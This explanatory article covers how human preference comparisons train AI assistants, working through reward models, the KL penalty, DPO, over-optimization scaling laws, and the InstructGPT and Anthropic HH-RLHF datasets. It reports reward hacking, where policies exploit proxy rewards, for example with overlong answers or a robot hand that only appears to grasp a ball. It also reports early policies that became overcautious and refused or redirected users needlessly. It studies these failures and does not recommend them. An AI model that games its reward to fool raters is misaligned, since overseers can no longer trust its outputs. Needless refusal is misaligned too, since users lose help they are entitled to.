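# Human preference data for training AI assistants, and the move toward open datasets

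## How human preferences are turned into an assistant's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Researchers developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language models that summarize text. Since 2022 it has been one of the main steps in turning a language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

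Developers use human preference data to shape an assistant's behaviour. In the simplest case, a person, called the annotator, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The resulting record is called a comparison, or preference pair. A few companies pay for most of this data and keep it private, but there are also a growing number of open datasets, which anyone can download under a stated licence and use to train or study a model. How well an open dataset can replace a private one depends on how the comparisons are used in training.

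### Why nobody writes down a formula for a good answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it produces a probability for every possible next token. Repeating this step yields a whole passage, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*, the opening of a course on RLHF. If the model is given a question, the passage won't necessarily answer it, because a question on a web page may be followed by its answer or by ten more questions from the same exam. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, starts from the premise that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives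 the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have that fact available, but nobody wants an assistant that asserts the misconception in half of its answers about the subject.

For some requests, developers can define a good answer and train the assistant towards that definition. A program can check a sum, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, and training on such verifiable rewards is now a large field. Most requests cannot be checked this way. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Any rule for judging poems, such as counting rhymes or penalising clichés, either lets bad poems through or needs a judge to apply it. Yet most readers can pick a favourite after one reading, even if they could not write a better poem themselves.

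*Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes this gap between judging and writing as one of the core intuitions for why the method works, and the gap holds for AI judges as well as for people. Relative judgements are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. But a comparison shows only that one answer was preferred to another, not whether either was good. A model can still learn from a pair of wrong answers if the annotator picked the less wrong one.

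### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues took their procedure from earlier work on summaries and extended it to requests of every kind. The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations much as it trained on web text, by raising the probability of each next token in the written answer. Afterwards, the model usually responds to a request by trying to fulfil it. This stage provides no signal about the model's own mistakes, because a demonstration contains one acceptable answer and no information about the many others the model might produce.

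Comparisons supply that signal through a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To build one, the team had annotators rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, mostly sampled from the fine-tuned model. The team showed several answers at once because a ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine answers yield 36. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent, however. When the team shuffled all comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted (roughly, it memorized its examples) within a single pass over the data. Keeping all comparisons from one prompt together in a single training step fixed this. A dataset's size in comparisons can therefore overstate how much independent data it contains.

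The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, swapped for a layer that produces the score. What connects scores to human choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 2.2 about 90%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match what annotators chose, by minimizing the average of

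$$-\log P(\text{the annotator's choice})$$

over the dataset. Take the pair with a gap of 1.1. If the annotator also preferred A, the loss is $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is about 1.39, and training narrows the gap with three times the force. Statisticians would recognize this as ordinary logistic regression on score differences, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents it.

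The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0.

The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. Real labels reflect ambiguous prompts, tired annotators, differences in expertise and disagreements about values, and *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the model only because it yields a simple loss. In the 75% case, everybody might slightly prefer A but choose B by mistake a quarter of the time, or three quarters of people might firmly prefer A while the rest, who want something else from an assistant, firmly prefer B. Both situations produce the same gap of 1.1, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels cannot distinguish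 them.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for InstructGPT) makes high-scoring answers more likely. This loop needs no annotators or labelled prompts, so a few tens of thousands of comparisons can guide training on a far larger number of answers, but any errors in the reward model are also repeated across those answers.

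### The KL penalty, worked through

Left to itself, the loop would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, however strange. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

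This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, and $Z(x)$ the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

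Suppose a model has only three possible answers to some prompt.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At $\beta = 1$, multiplying the starting probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, so the third answer gets most of the probability.

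Why not give the third answer everything? At $\beta = 1$ that policy would earn a reward of 2 and pay a penalty of $\log 5$, about 1.61, for a net 0.39. Leaving the model alone earns 0.70. The solution in the table earns 1.03. Another thing the formula makes plain is that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so the exact solution only reweights what the starting model could already have written. (In practice "could" covers a great deal, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.)

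Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, which approaches the solution by trial and adjustment.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that $Z(x)$ can be made to disappear. Take the logarithm of the solution above and rearrange it to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

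The last term depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a prediction of the annotator's choice that involves no reward model at all, only the policy and the starting model. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\sigma$ for the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for one comparison becomes

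$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimizing it over a dataset is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. The table provides a check on the algebra. At $\beta = 1$, the logs of the ratios of final to starting probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z$.

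Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and raises it more when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Without this weighting, training could make the model degenerate. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding short dialogues.

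This was a large change for anyone working with public data, because DPO needs only a file of comparisons and a starting model. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. Ideally, $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the original. The drawback is that DPO in its basic form learns only from the recorded pairs, whereas a reward model can score answers that appear in no dataset.

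### Over-optimization

The rewards in the worked example were made up. Real ones come from a model fitted to a limited number of human choices, and a policy that maximizes them will drift toward answers where the fit is bad. Measuring how much worse the answers get is expensive with people, because it takes new human judgements at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

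The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it for a while and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas described the gold score's gain $R$ well:

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad \text{for best-of-}n$$

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d) \qquad \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

Best-of-$n$ involves no training of the policy. It samples $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where all the improvement has been lost. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and declines more gently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, mistakenly gives the best-of-$n$ formula for reinforcement learning. The team settled on the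 best-of-$n$ formula after looking at values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that scored well partly by luck. Under simple assumptions, this slows the gain in quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes mainly from answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may score length highly everywhere, even at lengths no reader would prefer. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

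With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization, so a policy could be trained further before its gold score began to fall. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better result than one, but a single pass over four times as many did substantially better. The KL penalty was less useful than its reputation suggested. In this setup it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though the researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

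Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them too, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality can start to drop before training has completed one pass over the comparisons, and that the pattern recurs across methods and model sizes.

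How much data is enough? The 2022 experiment gave no clean rule, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The $\log M$ part arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best of $m$ random draws lies about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and no method can use the labels to find an answer better than the best one they cover. This suggests letting the KL budget grow with $\log M$, since a smaller budget leaves improvement unused and a larger one risks over-optimizing.

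Their experiment repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than the square root for that proxy when the labels were noisy, so the square root is less certain than the general shape. The team always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so "more data" here meant more prompts. Both this experiment and the 2022 one used a model as the judge.

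If the same shape holds for human labels, that is fairly good news for open datasets. In the formula alone, with a KL budget large enough not to limit the result, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by about 22%. A public dataset a hundredth the size of a company's would therefore start with a much smaller disadvantage than the size difference suggests, provided its labels are as good and cover the right kind of answers.

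That proviso matters because of a second kind of over-optimization, which Gao and colleagues list as the main limitation of their setup. Their gold model is right by definition, but human annotators sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. In an early RLHF experiment, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. Training on more labels of the same kind would only make a model learn such behaviour more reliably.

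### What one record holds

The simplest preference record contains a prompt, two answers and a mark for the better one. Collectors usually ask for more detail, most often with a scale that compares answers A and B. On a five-point scale, 1 means that A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, which forces a choice. Training often discards the detail from either scale. Lambert notes that in the early work with the eight-point scale, the reward model still received only a binary signal, so narrow and overwhelming preferences counted the same.

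Annotators can instead rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5. These ratings can be turned into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, collected an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 for each answer, along with yes-or-no marks for problems such as made-up facts, violent content and harmful advice. These extra fields take annotators time, but they let later users filter or relabel the data for purposes its collectors did not anticipate. Consumer products often collect only a thumbs up or down on a single answer, which requires training methods designed for unpaired feedback.

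In a conversation with several turns, annotators often judge only the answer to the last prompt and use the earlier turns as context. When they judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, so one long exchange can yield several training examples, all skewed towards one person's taste. Researchers also disagree about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers. A writer with a stake in the question may favour answers that agree with them. A separate judge avoids this problem but has to guess what the writer wanted, and would struggle to sustain a live conversation.

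Preference records seldom include the instructions given to annotators, and can be hard to interpret without them. These instructions are often long documents that set priorities and cover corner cases. For example, if one answer complies with a mildly dangerous request and another declines, an annotator told to put helpfulness first will prefer the answer that complies, while one told to put harmlessness first will prefer the refusal. In the data file, this difference in instructions looks like a disagreement between the annotators.

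### On-policy data and degrees of openness

In reinforcement learning, on-policy data strictly means data from the latest version of the policy. People who work with preferences use the term more loosely, for comparisons between answers written by the model in training or a closely related one. The need for such data follows from the over-optimization curve. A reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those in its comparisons, and models differ in their phrasing, length and errors. Comparisons between an older model's answers may depend on mistakes that a newer model never makes, and contain nothing about the mistakes it does make. Later work on open reward models provides direct evidence for this. Lambert explains that demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning do not need to be on-policy, because they are used to train a model that has so far only learned to predict text.

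Since the policy changes as it trains, even a perfectly matched dataset becomes outdated. Developers can address this by working in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and fitting a new reward model before continuing training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ equal rounds cover the same total distance $d$, the gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single round. They assumed that the constants stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, but tested neither assumption. Still, the estimate is consistent with several developers' reports of gains from repeated rounds.

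An open preference dataset contains comparisons from one round of data collection. Anyone who uses it to train a different model is training on off-policy data, because the responses being compared came from someone else's model.

Open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, let anyone run the model, fine-tune it or sample answers from it, but don't show which judgements shaped it. Open data means the comparisons themselves, which others can use to train a new reward model, search for biases and remove bad labels. Published annotator instructions can show whether, for example, a preference for long answers came from a rule or from the annotators' own taste. The collection method covers everything else someone would need to repeat the data collection: how the collectors found, screened and paid the annotators, which models wrote the answers, what the interface looked like, and which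 records were thrown away. Only publishing the collection method addresses the on-policy problem, because it lets another group collect fresh comparisons on its own model.

Developers often release some parts of this work and not others. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT's annotators but kept the comparisons private, and many developers publish a model's weights but nothing about the preference data used to train it. Even a dataset with a generous licence may come with little explanation of how its owners made it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams skip human data and use labels from AI models or reward models that others have trained.

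## InstructGPT: a small private dataset

OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. They were versions of GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and became the default on OpenAI's API, the service through which customers use its models. The company described the method in detail but did not release the preference comparisons. In 2020 it had published the comparisons from a narrower project on summarizing Reddit posts, so the two cases together show what outsiders gain from a release.

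### The summarization dataset

The 2020 project followed a partial failure a year earlier, when OpenAI used 60,000 human labels to train GPT-2, a smaller model, to summarize. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the annotators preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy. The researchers had asked the annotators only to ensure accuracy, and it is hard to find inaccuracies in a copied sentence.

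In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore managed their annotators much more closely. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors paid by the hour. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls and tracked how often annotators agreed with them. On a subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

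The task was to summarize a post in fewer than 48 tokens. Annotators compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons. The rate was 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries. Length explains some of the gain, because annotators tended to like longer summaries and the models trained on comparisons drifted to the longest length allowed. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, controlling for length cut the preference rate from 70% to 65%.

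The code repository for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) offers 64,832 comparisons for download. A typical record contains the post, both summaries, the name of the model or person that wrote each summary, the annotator's choice, a confidence score and an anonymous code for the annotator. Outsiders can use these fields to train a new reward model, measure how much annotators prefer longer summaries, or look for annotators whose choices differ from everyone else's. The repository also has code for running OpenAI's reward model and trained policy.

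### Forty contractors and their prompts

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final selection by judgement.

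The contractors also had to write the first prompts, because people using GPT-3 mostly gave it text to continue and seldom sent instructions. Once an early InstructGPT model was available on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, the team could use the prompts customers typed there. The team removed personal information and near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and kept prompts from customers in the test set out of the training set.

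| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Even the first row overstates how much people wrote. Many contractor prompts were an instruction with several worked examples, and the team made multiple training records from one instruction by choosing different subsets of its examples. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

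The second row understates the number of comparisons. Ranking four to nine answers yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million, minus ties, which the team dropped. The contractors completed only 33,207 ranking tasks to produce them, or roughly 830 each.

The reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the comparisons together, because the comparisons overlap. When nine answers are ranked, each appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass over the shuffled pool trained the model on each answer eight separate times. When the team kept each prompt's comparisons together, the model scored every answer only once, which also saved a good deal of computing.

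### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators shown the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group, which had passed no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore probably didn't produce the agreement, unless the two groups judged very different pairs.

Agreement between annotators limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Suppose annotators judge independently and a reward model always picks the answer most of them would choose. At 72.6% agreement, it would match a single annotator's choice about 84% of the time if the same share of annotators dissented on every pair, but only about 73% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The actual reward models reached 72.4% on annotators whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% on annotators whose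 labels were not. They may have been near the limit or about 11 points below it. Finding out would require several labels for each pair, but the team usually collected one to save money.

### Results

The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Annotators compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning alone. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In a direct comparison, they chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

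GPT-3 was a fairly weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Giving it a prefix with examples of the desired behaviour cut InstructGPT's win rate to 71%. The test prompts also came from people who were already using an InstructGPT model, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The unscreened annotators had similar preferences, so the models had probably not just learned the quirks of 40 people.

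Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, such as classifying reviews, rewritten as instructions. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 private demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues think the public tasks were too easy to grade and too narrow. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The private data had an advantage because its prompts came largely from the same source as the test prompts. FLAN and T0 also contain no comparisons, so the experiment did not test open preference data. It does suggest that a small dataset matched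 to what users ask can produce a better model than a large dataset without that match.

Other results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about equally toxic text without that request, and much more toxic text when asked to be toxic. Tests for social bias showed no improvement. Training on customers' requests also lowered scores on several academic benchmarks, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning.

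Training InstructGPT took far less computing than training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Together, the two steps used under 2% as much computing as GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the same figure. OpenAI concluded that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

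### What outsiders could reproduce

The paper describes the procedure closely enough to copy, including the loss function, learning rates, strength of the KL penalty, screening test and labelling interface. But it leaves out some details, such as whether the reinforcement learning prompts also appeared in other stages, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Customers used updated versions of the models, which OpenAI trained on the same human data with a slightly different method.

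OpenAI's public repository for *InstructGPT* (2022) contains a model card (a short account of a model and its limits), sample outputs on academic benchmarks and two sets of annotator instructions, but no prompts, demonstrations or comparisons from the training data. OpenAI had told Playground customers that it might train on their prompts, and publishing them would have gone well beyond that notice. The Reddit posts of 2020 didn't raise this problem because they were already public. Privacy can't fully explain the omission, though, because contractors had written thousands of the prompts.

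The two published sets of instructions cover InstructGPT's final evaluations and toxicity tests, not the collection of its training data. In the evaluations, annotators generally had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. Annotators labelling the training data instead put helpfulness to the user first. A team could easily mistake the published instructions for the training rules, and following them would produce comparisons with different priorities from those that shaped InstructGPT.

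Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, credits the InstructGPT guidelines as a partial source for a much shorter set of rules. Under these rules, annotators mark on an eight-point scale which answer they personally find more useful. The rules omit the trade-off with truthfulness and harmlessness.

Another group could repeat the method with its own annotators, prompts and starting model, but it could not audit the original work without OpenAI's comparisons. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors it might depend on. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", and the reward model learned that preference. Outsiders cannot test this explanation because they cannot see whether annotators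 really favoured hedged answers to simple questions.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group of paid contractors, not with human values in general. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

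The researchers count themselves as a second influence, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in the chat room. The screening test strengthened that influence by selecting people who agreed with them. Customers, also an unusual group, shaped the data through their prompts. For most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. A customer's interests can also differ from those of its product's users, for example if the customer wants to maximize the time users spend on the product.

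The unscreened annotators used in the test do little to widen this group, because they came from the same two suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to that group's members. Their data offered little basis for doing so, because most comparisons had only one label and the only demographic information came from a small anonymous survey. They accept that no single system could match everyone's preferences at once, and propose models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

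### Recipes since 2022

The three stages remained the standard recipe until about 2023. Developers then added more rounds of training and, in 2024, verifiable rewards. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems at the centre of its R1 model. By 2026 several developers were training separate models for specialties such as coding or mathematics, then teaching one final model to match them all. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Lambert warns that the resources required are quickly putting complete, state-of-the-art post-training out of reach for most researchers, regardless of what data they can download.

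## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: an early public release

In April 2022, three months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Anthropic described a similar project and began putting its preference comparisons online. The dataset is known as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless".

### Two tasks in one chat window

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to chat with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the crowdworker saw two possible answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

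In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with anything that could be done in text, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, called red teaming, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. For training, the answer they did not pick is treated as the preferred one.

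Crowdworkers chose between two answers on an eight-point scale. The instructions were to use the middle buttons when the answers were about equally good or bad. The team threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and, for the rest, kept only which answer was preferred. Lambert notes that the interface also had room for comments and a rating of the whole conversation.

Anthropic's researchers largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and didn't screen them on their labels. They instead assessed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. Although the instructions warned that the model often made things up, crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

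Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only 63% of about 320 test comparisons, whereas OpenAI's annotators and researchers had agreed 77% of the time on summaries. If every pair has a right answer, and both groups find it independently and equally often, each would have to be right on about 75% of pairs to agree 63% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unusually hard. They also found that agreement fell as conversations became more sophisticated, so low agreement does not necessarily mean careless work.

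### New models every week

The team collected the data in three batches, each with better models than the last.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

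The data contains about 162,000 comparisons, 73% of them about helpfulness. Anthropic had trained the starting model to behave as though every chat followed a set of sample conversations with a good assistant, rather than training it on written demonstrations.

The team repeated the weekly cycle for about five weeks. In each round, they added comparisons from the latest policies to the existing data and retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch. They wanted more comparisons between good answers because the reward models became unreliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. RLHF also tends to make a model's answers less varied, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

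As the answers improved from batch to batch, they became harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice on 74% of test comparisons from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

To test whether the newer data was worth collecting, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only the first batch and the other an even mix of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. This is firmer evidence for repeated rounds than the estimate by Gao and colleagues. But it doesn't show why the rounds helped, because the newer answers were both better and closer to what the final policy would write.

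### Reward and distance from the starting model

For much of training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this with a short argument about small changes. Suppose training moves the policy a small distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction. Nobody has yet optimized the starting model for reward, so the reward changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the starting point, so it grows with $\varepsilon^2$:

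$$\text{reward gain} \approx g\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx c\,\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{reward gain} \approx \frac{g}{\sqrt{c}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $g$ and $c$ are constants. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. The straight line suggests that the model stayed fairly close to its starting point for most of the training. Bai and colleagues speculate that RLHF mainly picks out behaviour the model already had while it is in this region, and teaches new skills only when the model moves further away. The lines for models of different sizes were also roughly parallel, so a run on a small model might help predict the results of a run on a larger one.

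The reward in this relation is the reward model's score, so over-optimization can inflate it. To check, the team split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Crowdworkers' ratings of the weekly models also did not match what the reward models predicted. Over-optimization therefore appeared with human labels too, not only in the later experiments that used a model as the judge.

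The KL penalty had little effect. Bai and colleagues set its strength at 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty reduced the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This is partly unavoidable, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. Training on both kinds worked better, especially for large reward models, but early policies still became far too cautious, recommending therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

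Bai and colleagues attribute much of this to their own instructions. Refusing is easy to learn, and a flat "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on a red-teaming prompt. A better answer might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which the team called acting as a "hostage negotiator". The dataset contained few such answers because crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the model had usually already said something harmful. The comparisons therefore trained the policy to avoid bad replies but provided little guidance on how to write good ones.

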